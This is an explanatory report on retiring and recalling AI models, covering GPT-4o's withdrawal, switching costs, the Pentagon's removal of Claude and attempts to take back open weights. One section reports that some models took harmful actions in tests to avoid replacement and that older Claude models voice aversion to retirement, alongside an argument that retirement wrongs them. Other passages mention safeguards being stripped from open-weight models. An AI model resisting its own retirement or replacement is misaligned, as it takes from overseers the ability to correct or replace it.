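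In February 2026, some GPT-4o users also tried to move their companion by setting up their own versions through the API and using the original GPT-4o to train them. Withdrawing a model from one product gives people who are attached to it a reason to look for it elsewhere. If the provider withdrew the model because it harmed vulnerable people, those most at risk may be among the most likely to seek it out, and a home-made version may lack the safeguards the provider had added.

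### Why did the second removal hold?

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because the improvements were in place and few people still used the old model. It has not explained why it resisted the protests in February after giving in to them in August, so any explanation of the change is partly inference.

The most likely reason is that far fewer people had something to lose. In August OpenAI changed the default model for everyone, and the protest included people attached to GPT-4o, people who had built their work around it, and people who were disappointed by GPT-5. By February free users had been without GPT-4o for six months and most subscribers had moved to GPT-5.2, so only the most committed users were left. Some of them posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, but even if all 100,000 daily users had been paying $20 a month and left for good, OpenAI would have lost $24 million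 a year.

The earlier reversal probably helped too. Some subscribers had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work to a new model, and they got six months. On this reading, restoring GPT-4o in August was more an overdue transition period than a defeat for OpenAI. Altman had also not promised to keep the model permanently. OpenAI had said in August that the model's future would depend on use, so it could cite the low figure in January without breaking its word.

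The role of the lawsuits is less clear. They gave OpenAI a reason to stop offering the model to consumers, and seven were filed between the two removals. But OpenAI kept selling older versions of GPT-4o to developers for most of 2026, which would be odd if it thought the model was too dangerous to run. The company may have believed the danger came from long personal conversations in ChatGPT, or the lawsuits may have had little to do with the decision.

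OpenAI was also partly responsible for the low use, because it had changed the default model, cut off free users and sent emotional conversations to other models. A provider can reduce a popular model's use in this way and then cite the low use as a reason to retire it. Campaigners see this as unfair, but it is also a fairly gentle way to withdraw a model, since most people stop using it without noticing much of a loss.

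Attached users delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months but did not prevent it. The delay helped people who needed time to adjust. If the crisis scores from Keeman and Keeman are a fair guide, it also put subscribers at risk, because they could keep confiding in a model that was worse at noticing danger. Switching sensitive conversations to other models, as OpenAI did, would have reduced that risk but not removed it. The company would not have faced this trade-off if it had never released GPT-4o, but its users would have missed out on nearly two years of a model that many of them loved.

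### How much should a small group count?

An obvious objection to all this evidence is that the protesters were few and self-selected. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, about four each, and just over 30 people attended a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 28 February 2026. Wu's sample is much larger but has the same bias, because people who use a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o will want to keep it. Lai adds that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

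The objection is right about how common attachment was. None of these studies can show what share of ChatGPT's users felt attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's figure suggests that few felt strongly enough to keep choosing it. The evidence doesn't support predicting mass distress whenever a company retires a model.

It works less well as a reason to ignore the protesters. One in a thousand users of a very large service is still many people, and for some of them the loss may be serious. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought healthy users would probably be fine but some could grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Such people may have fewer alternatives than most, and some may never post about what they have lost. In the surveys of how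 much people would accept to give up AI for a month, the answers were similarly uneven.

Small groups can also change what a company does. OpenAI has said that it brought GPT-4o back after feedback from "a subset" of its subscribers. Whether a withdrawal lasts may depend more on how organised and persistent the affected people are than on how typical they are. A developer judging whether a withdrawal is right should estimate how many people it will harm and how badly, and the volume of posts is a poor guide to either.

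Inertia alone would not explain why some users still missed GPT-4o months later. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. In October a long-standing campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. By then campaigners were asking for much less than they had in August 2025, and according to 量子位 OpenAI had not responded. These are the most devoted users, however, and nobody appears to have followed a representative group to see how long users felt the loss.

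### Does the model itself have a stake?

The coalition's fallback request matches Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its retired models. Anthropic made that promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* in November 2025. It also covers models the company uses heavily in-house, and lasts for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave four reasons why retiring a model has downsides even when a better one is available. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from old ones. In tests, some models have taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced. And "most speculatively", in Anthropic's words, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

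Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retirement, record any preferences about how future models are developed and used, and keep the record with the weights. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a pilot support page for them.

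Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and that developers can apply for API access. In its interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

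Anima Labs, a small research group that studies language models, thinks this is not enough. Its founders wrote in *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) that retiring models is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options while so much about the models is uncertain. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), a later essay written on the group's behalf, reports that many models, particularly older Claude models, express a strong aversion to their own retirement, and concludes that retiring them is disrespectful. Newer models express much less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer and that this may have damaged them. Starlight calls the essay unfinished, and the founders did not review it before publication.

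A sceptic can reply that language models learn from human writing, much of it by people who fear death, so a model that writes about dreading its end may be reproducing that writing without dreading anything. A model's answers also depend on how it is asked. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias the answers, and Opus 3, an older Claude model, described itself as "at peace" with its retirement. Starlight's interpretation also means that no answer from a model could count against the objection, because aversion would show that retirement wrongs the model and a lack of aversion would show that the developer has damaged it.

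These replies show that the models' statements are weak evidence, but not that models have no interests. If there is a small chance that they do, Anthropic's approach of taking precautions that require few resources makes sense. One such precaution is keeping the weights, so that a retired model could be run again. But a company can keep the weights for decades without ever running the model, so this falls well short of what Anima Labs wants.

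Retirement is not obviously worse for a model than never being released, even if models have interests of their own. A withheld model also sits unused, and it has had fewer conversations than a retired one. If being switched off is bad for a model, withholding it may harm it at least as much as releasing it and later shutting it down. To show that retirement is worse, someone would have to identify a harm that depends on release, such as the loss of relationships the model formed with its users. Losing those relationships also caused most of the harm to people when GPT-4o was retired.

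## What does removal cost the organisations that rely on a model?

An organisation that loses an AI model has to find a replacement, adapt its software, retrain its staff and check that everything still works. Economists call the costs of changing suppliers, apart from the price of the new product, switching costs. An organisation that never adopted the model has none of these costs. They usually start small and grow while the model stays in use, so withdrawing a model after a year will impose higher costs than withdrawing it after a month.

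### How dependence builds

Suppose an insurer starts using a hosted model to sort claims letters. An employee writes a prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each letter) and adjusts it until the results look right. These adjustments suit that model, and another might need different ones. The insurer also collects some test letters and sets a pass mark based on what this model can do. If the model were withdrawn at this stage, replacing it might take a day or two.

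Next, programmers connect the model to the claims database and write software that relies on answers in a certain form, so a change of model can break it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems and passed the answers, unedited, to an automatic checker. The share that ran correctly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March one, so a replacement can be better at the task and still break the software that depends on it.

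Staff also learn which of a model's answers need a second look, and that knowledge may not apply to its successor. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official interviewed in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, worried that people would keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one made different ones.

The insurer's lawyers and security team, who cleared the old model, may also have to review its replacement from scratch. And the insurer may have contracts that promise its customers faster decisions, which it can only deliver with a model.

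Last, the organisation loses its old way of working. The clerks who used to sort the letters have moved to other jobs, and nobody has updated the manual procedure. Removing the model now leaves the insurer worse off than before it adopted the model, at least until it hires and trains new people. Many organisations never become this dependent, and someone who only uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has little to rebuild.

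### Arthur's account of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) why a technology becomes harder to dislodge as more people use it. In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. For a customer who naturally prefers B, the value of each is:

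- technology A: *a* + *s* × (number of A's users)
- technology B: *b* + *s* × (number of B's users), where *b* is larger than *a*

Even this customer will choose A once A's lead in users exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that one technology eventually locks in this way, that a few chance early choices can decide which, and that it may be the worse one.

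If *b* − *a* is 10 and *s* is 0.5, for example, A locks in when it is more than 20 users ahead. When A is 100 users ahead, getting a customer who prefers B to choose B takes a subsidy of just over 40, and at 200 ahead, just over 90. With AI models, the advantage of having more users might come from ready-made software connections, published advice and job applicants who already know the product.

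Customers in Arthur's model choose once and never switch, so it explains why people keep choosing a popular product better than it explains what they lose when the product is withdrawn. If a provider shuts A down, all its customers have to move at the same time, and B gains the advantage of having many users. But each customer still has to pay for their own move. If A shuts down after a month, when 100 customers would each have to spend $2,000, the total is $200,000. If it shuts down a year later, when 1,000 customers have each built enough around it to need $20,000, the total is $20 million. That is a hundred times as much, because the number of customers and the cost per customer have both grown tenfold.

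How fast these costs grow depends on the product. Wu cites a 2002 study of online stockbrokers by Pei-Yu Chen and Lorin Hitt, who found that switching costs varied substantially between brokers.

### How much notice do providers give?

Providers routinely retire models, and their notice periods show how long they expect customers to take to switch to another model. Google announces retirements in the changelog for its Gemini API, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods.

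| Provider | Notice of retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; previews may get about two weeks | The standard API stops accepting them |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error |
| Google | Varies: 15 days for the video model Veo 3, 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google sends some of them to a newer model |

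Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025, although it guarantees its newer models a minimum life of about a year. Google can move faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later deprecated it and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

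Automatic rerouting keeps software running, but on a model that the customer may not have tested. If requests fail instead, the problem is at least obvious. Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation still set to Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working on that date. If Anthropic had quietly substituted a newer model, most of these automations would probably have kept working, but a few might have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

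Software can also break when a provider keeps a model available but changes which settings it accepts. Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which adjusts how varied a model's answers are, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Programs that use that version and still send the setting get an error.

Research on older kinds of software supports giving notice before removal. Wu cites Jerin Yasmin and colleagues (2020), who studied web APIs and argued that providers should mark a feature as deprecated before removing it and tell developers what to use instead. The large AI companies mostly do this, but notice helps less when a project moves slowly. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a developer described returning to a nearly finished application after a break and finding that its model would be discontinued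 in two months. The developer feared having to pay many times more for another model, though a reply said this would not be necessary.

These periods apply only to planned retirements. A government can override any schedule, as in the suspension of Claude Fable 5 (*What happened when governments ordered deployed models offline?*).

### Do people keep their old skills?

Advance notice gives an organisation time to change its software, but it may not bring back skills that people have stopped practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI can erode skills. It studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting bowel growths during colonoscopies, then used it on some days and not on others.

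Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after they started using an AI system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it was still significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the system to point out growths and searched less carefully without it.

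The comparison can't prove that AI caused the drop, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second (734 of them with AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

Even with the system, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate both with and without it. Doctors may also have been paying less attention on all days, with the system only partly making up for it.

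If even half of the drop was due to lost skill, removing the system would leave patients temporarily worse off than if the clinics had never had it. It is unclear how long this would last, because the doctors never gave the system up for good. Experienced doctors might recover in a few weeks. Doctors who trained with AI from the start would have no earlier skill to recover, so the problem could grow as they replace older staff.

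### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the model but insisted on contract terms that barred its use in fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a ban with six months to comply.

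By then the military relied heavily on Claude. It was the first AI model approved for classified networks, and the software company Palantir had built it into Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and that the hard part was everything around the model. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes Maven workflows that Palantir would have to rebuild, and developers who stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff had gone back to querying data by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

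Some people resisted. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. The military kept using Claude in its operations in Iran. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department's AI chief expected it to take more than a month just to begin the transition there. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the department also allowed exemptions where "no viable alternative exists".

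The deadline for contractors to remove Claude moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the last change came from a second memo, almost identical to the first, that restarted the 180-day period. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Contractors had to look for Claude in products they had bought from other companies, where it was not always obvious.

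The removal went faster than the certification estimate suggested. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The whole process took about seven months.

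How replacing Claude affected the Pentagon's work is harder to determine. Palantir's technology chief said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Both men had reasons to present the change as a success, and operations can continue undisturbed while staff spend months rebuilding what relied on the old model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to those systems' lack of agents and API access, so this doesn't show that the new models were worse.

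The courts have so far left the removal in place. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down the government's wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Former officials have since asked the court to reconsider. If it reversed the ruling, the Pentagon could take Claude back but would face the costs of switching back.

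A determined customer with good alternatives can evidently remove a model it relies on. Within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply the classified networks. But seven months is a long time to take if a model is being removed because it is dangerous, and many of the people ordered to stop using Claude kept using it during those months.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

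The speed of the move supports an objection to this argument, which is that dependence on any particular model matters less each year if one model can replace another and tools can handle most of the switching. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, and Maven's users can now choose among several. OpenAI lets developers ask Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the recommended replacement. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved customers' custom GPTs to newer models. Frequent retirements may also help, because a company that has to change models every year has good reason to keep its tests up to date.

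The objection is largely right about software, but weaker on the other work that switching models requires. OpenAI still advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before switching. Codex can change the insurer's code in minutes, but someone at the insurer has to decide whether the new model's mistakes are acceptable, and the lawyers may want to do another review. Keeping a second model ready reduces the work of switching by doing some of it in advance (*How can a deployment be built so that it can be undone?*).

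Interchangeable models also make it easier for customers to cope with losing one model, but not with losing a capability altogether. OpenAI ended API access to its video model Sora 2 in September 2026 and recommended no replacement, but customers could still buy video generation from Google. If a government made every provider withdraw a capability, customers would have nowhere to move. They might also depend on it more by then, because a company that expects to find another model has less reason to keep people who can do the work without AI.

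## Can a released model be taken back?

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it chose because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have made. Switching off a hosted model stops people from using it, but rivals may already have learned from it, and users keep whatever they made with it.

### What a download gives away

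Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The developer can't revoke copies of the model, and can't monitor or moderate how people use it. More people can get the model, and they can customise it more freely and run it on their own machines.

The provider of a hosted model receives every prompt and can record it. When someone runs a downloaded copy at home, the prompts never leave their machine, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer of a hosted model can also detect unusual activity, investigate abuse and update safeguards, but loses these powers over any downloaded copy.

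A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the correction works only where people adopt it, and that anyone who benefits from the flaw will keep the old version. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models.

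A licence gives a developer little control over a released model, because the developer can enforce it only against someone it can identify and take to court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence forbade military use.

Developers regain a little of this control when a model is too expensive for most people to run themselves. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Even compressed versions need expensive hardware. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go through a hosting company, and a developer could ask the main hosts to drop it. That would cut off many casual users, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded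 criminal group with its own machines, and developers would usually worry most about those users.

### Four attempts to take weights back

Meta's LLaMA was an early test of whether a developer could contain a model's weights once they had spread. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, using BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers. Others put copies on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

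Meta responded with takedown requests. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, it asked GitHub to remove one repository and said that most of the copies made from it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories. BitTorrent has no central host that Meta could send a similar request to. In a June letter published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that the model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". Meta itself later published the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2.

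LLaMA became public through a leak rather than a decision by Meta. The case still matters for developers that plan to share weights only with approved researchers, because one recipient was enough to make a restricted release public.

Microsoft moved much faster with WizardLM-2 in April 2024, but copies of the model remained available. Its researchers deleted the model within hours of releasing it, explaining that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, as Android Authority reported. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a hosting company, had also put it on its own service. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI told customers that they could still try the model there under another name, and published results from its own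 toxicity tests.

Google's removal of Gemma in 2025 was narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that a model from this open-weight family invented criminal allegations against her. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reported that Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool. Google left the weights available to developers.

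In a second letter, quoted in the press release *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Blackburn objected that Gemma "has not been contained" because developers had already built its weights into hundreds of applications. Blackburn also wrote that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. Google can correct Gemini for all its users, but it could not have fully met Blackburn's demand to shut its models down completely, because other people held copies of Gemma.

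In the most recent attempt, the distributor Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3 in early October 2026. The copy's creator had removed the model's safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that similar copies were still on the site a month later, including one from the same creator. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

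This case also had the most at stake. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Even thoroughly cleaning up altered copies would have left the original, which was downloaded about 410,000 times within weeks of its release, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. One person may account for many downloads, but anyone who has the original can alter it again.

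These four cases probably make recall look slightly more hopeless than it is, because nobody would write about an obscure model that was deleted before anyone had copied it. Even when copies survive, a takedown makes the model harder to find and discourages companies that worry about lawsuits. But a developer can hardly count on obscurity for a model that people want, and people had already copied WizardLM-2 when it was taken down a few hours after release.

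### Testing for the worst before release

A developer that can't fix a model after release has to find its problems before release. Testing only the version it releases isn't enough, because people can undo the safeguards in open weights. Toh and Jain put the cost at a few hundred dollars, and argue that a safety test of the original therefore reveals little about the versions other people will make. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further on harmless data.

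OpenAI tried to deal with this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. Its researchers simulated a capable attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The altered model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports a difference of only 1.2 percentage points on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other leading open-weight models scored about the same. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and went ahead.

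This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous requests, but it only measures what one team managed in August 2025. Later attackers may have better training methods, better tools to connect to the model, or more time. If one of them gets further than OpenAI did, OpenAI can't undo the release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Similarly, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction. But because Opus 4.6 is a hosted model, Anthropic can tighten its safeguards if new evidence appears.

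Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model's weights contain less of it for an attacker to recover. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted later tampering far better than models made safe after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. In one of these studies, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out material related to biological threats. The resulting models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material.

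Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine. Researchers also don't know precisely which training text produces which ability, so filtering is probably more useful against biological weapons than against hacking. A model can help with most office work without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing ordinary software. Attempts to make a finished model forget what it has learned have done worse than filtering, often hiding the knowledge without removing it.

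Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights while they test it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime (see *What does releasing in stages achieve?*).

### What a hosted model leaves behind

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, so it can stop further use, but it can't undo what other people have already learned from the model. The most direct way to learn from a model is distillation, in which a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

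The outputs of a hosted model can remain available after the model is shut down. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Alpaca by training the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples they had generated with one of OpenAI's hosted models. They soon took down their public demonstration, partly because Alpaca gave false answers. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down the model that had generated the examples. The examples remained free to download, and other developers used them to train their own models.

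Distillation has since become a source of dispute between large companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its count of exchanges does not show how much they improved the rivals' models. But if the accusation is correct, retiring the Claude models involved would not remove any capabilities the rivals had gained.

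A distilled model is usually an incomplete copy. In 2026 the British and American government testing institutes jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was the best open-weight model the institutes had tested at offensive cyber tasks but was well behind the leading American models, and suggested distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could leave such a gap because a rival can copy only the answers a model gives. If the provider blocks the most dangerous requests, the rival gets no examples of how to carry them out.

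Rivals also learn from a release that a capability is possible. Research is expensive partly because most ideas fail, and a company that has seen a competitor succeed can spend more confidently. However, competitors can learn this even if the model is never widely released. Anthropic has offered Mythos, its version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. But Mythos's existence and test scores were public, so Z.ai could compare the two models score by score when it announced GLM-5.3. To keep competitors from learning what is possible, a developer would have to keep the model's existence and results secret as well as restrict access to it.

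Some of a model's output also ends up in other models' training data without anyone planning it. People publish articles, code and forum answers that they wrote with the model's help, and developers later collect training text from the same websites. This probably matters less than deliberate distillation, because the text is scattered and mixed with much human writing. Nobody could easily remove it, though, since few people label what they wrote with AI.

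Finally, users keep what they made with the model, and much of it is useful. Software written with a retired model still runs, and if a bank used the model to find and fix a flaw in its systems, the flaw stays fixed. A developer that counts only the lasting harms of a release will overestimate the benefit of withholding it.

Anyone with a model's published weights can keep giving it new tasks indefinitely. When a hosted model is closed, someone who has saved a million of its answers would still have to pay to train another model on them, and the result may be worse. Closing a hosted model therefore removes a good deal of the capability, particularly if the provider acts before rivals have collected many answers.

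### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and tests from 2026 give more precise figures. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared models more broadly in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

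| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
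| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

A reasonable estimate of the delay in mid-2026 is therefore about six months overall and four to seven months in cybersecurity. For most of 2025, AISI measured a delay of six to ten months in cybersecurity. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

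These figures describe past releases, and AISI warned against using them to predict when open models would match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Later results suggest that an open-weight model can catch up almost at once in one skill and stay well behind in a closely related one. Baptista and Chen reported in August that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

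### What does one more release add?

If people can already download something nearly as good, publishing another model may add little harm. Under this marginal-risk argument, a developer should judge a release by how much harm it adds to what people could do anyway. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and 103 if a new model came out. The developer should weigh the model's benefits against the three additional attacks, even if criminals used the model in all 103.

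Kapoor and colleagues turned this argument into a set of questions. An analyst should identify the threat, then ask how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst should then examine the evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state any uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these questions to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, they found that most of the studies had not clearly measured what open models added. They wrote this in early 2024, when the models were much weaker. The lack of clear measurements does not show that the added risk was small then, let alone that it is small now.

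The same argument applies to withdrawing a hosted model, which prevents only the harm that people can't do with another one. This is why it mattered in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 that other models could produce the same outputs (*What happened when governments ordered deployed models offline?*). Uren (2026) draws a similar conclusion about restricting Anthropic's most capable hacking model in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, given how quickly open models are improving.

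Restricting a leading model is still useful if open models are six months behind. It keeps the model's abilities away from most attackers for about six months, and software companies can use that time to repair the flaws the model finds. For this reason, AISI describes the delay as preparation time. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights six months before anyone else would have done so can never take the model back, but most of the harm it adds falls within those six months, because attackers could have used another model after that.

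An open-weight model also has to be compared with other open-weight models. Publishing weights may add a lot of risk even if a hosted model can already do the same things, because the hosted model's provider can watch for attackers and close their accounts, whereas nobody can monitor a published copy. Zhang notes that people who make such comparisons often lack an agreed baseline. OpenAI handled this fairly well in its tests of gpt-oss by comparing it with both open-weight and hosted models.

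Tse and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk accumulate. If ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% over what it was just before, the risk ends up 63% higher than at the start. Yet every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Developers who judge each release against the one before it can therefore approve a series of steps that nobody would have accepted as a single decision. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the whole trend, but no single developer is responsible for the total.

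### Irreversibility as protection

For people who use open-weight models, the irreversibility of the release can be the main attraction. AISI, which calls the misuse risk from open-weight release "persistent and irreversible", also says that open-weight models offer a dependable base "that providers can't change or deprecate". A business built on a downloaded model can keep using it for as long as its hardware works.

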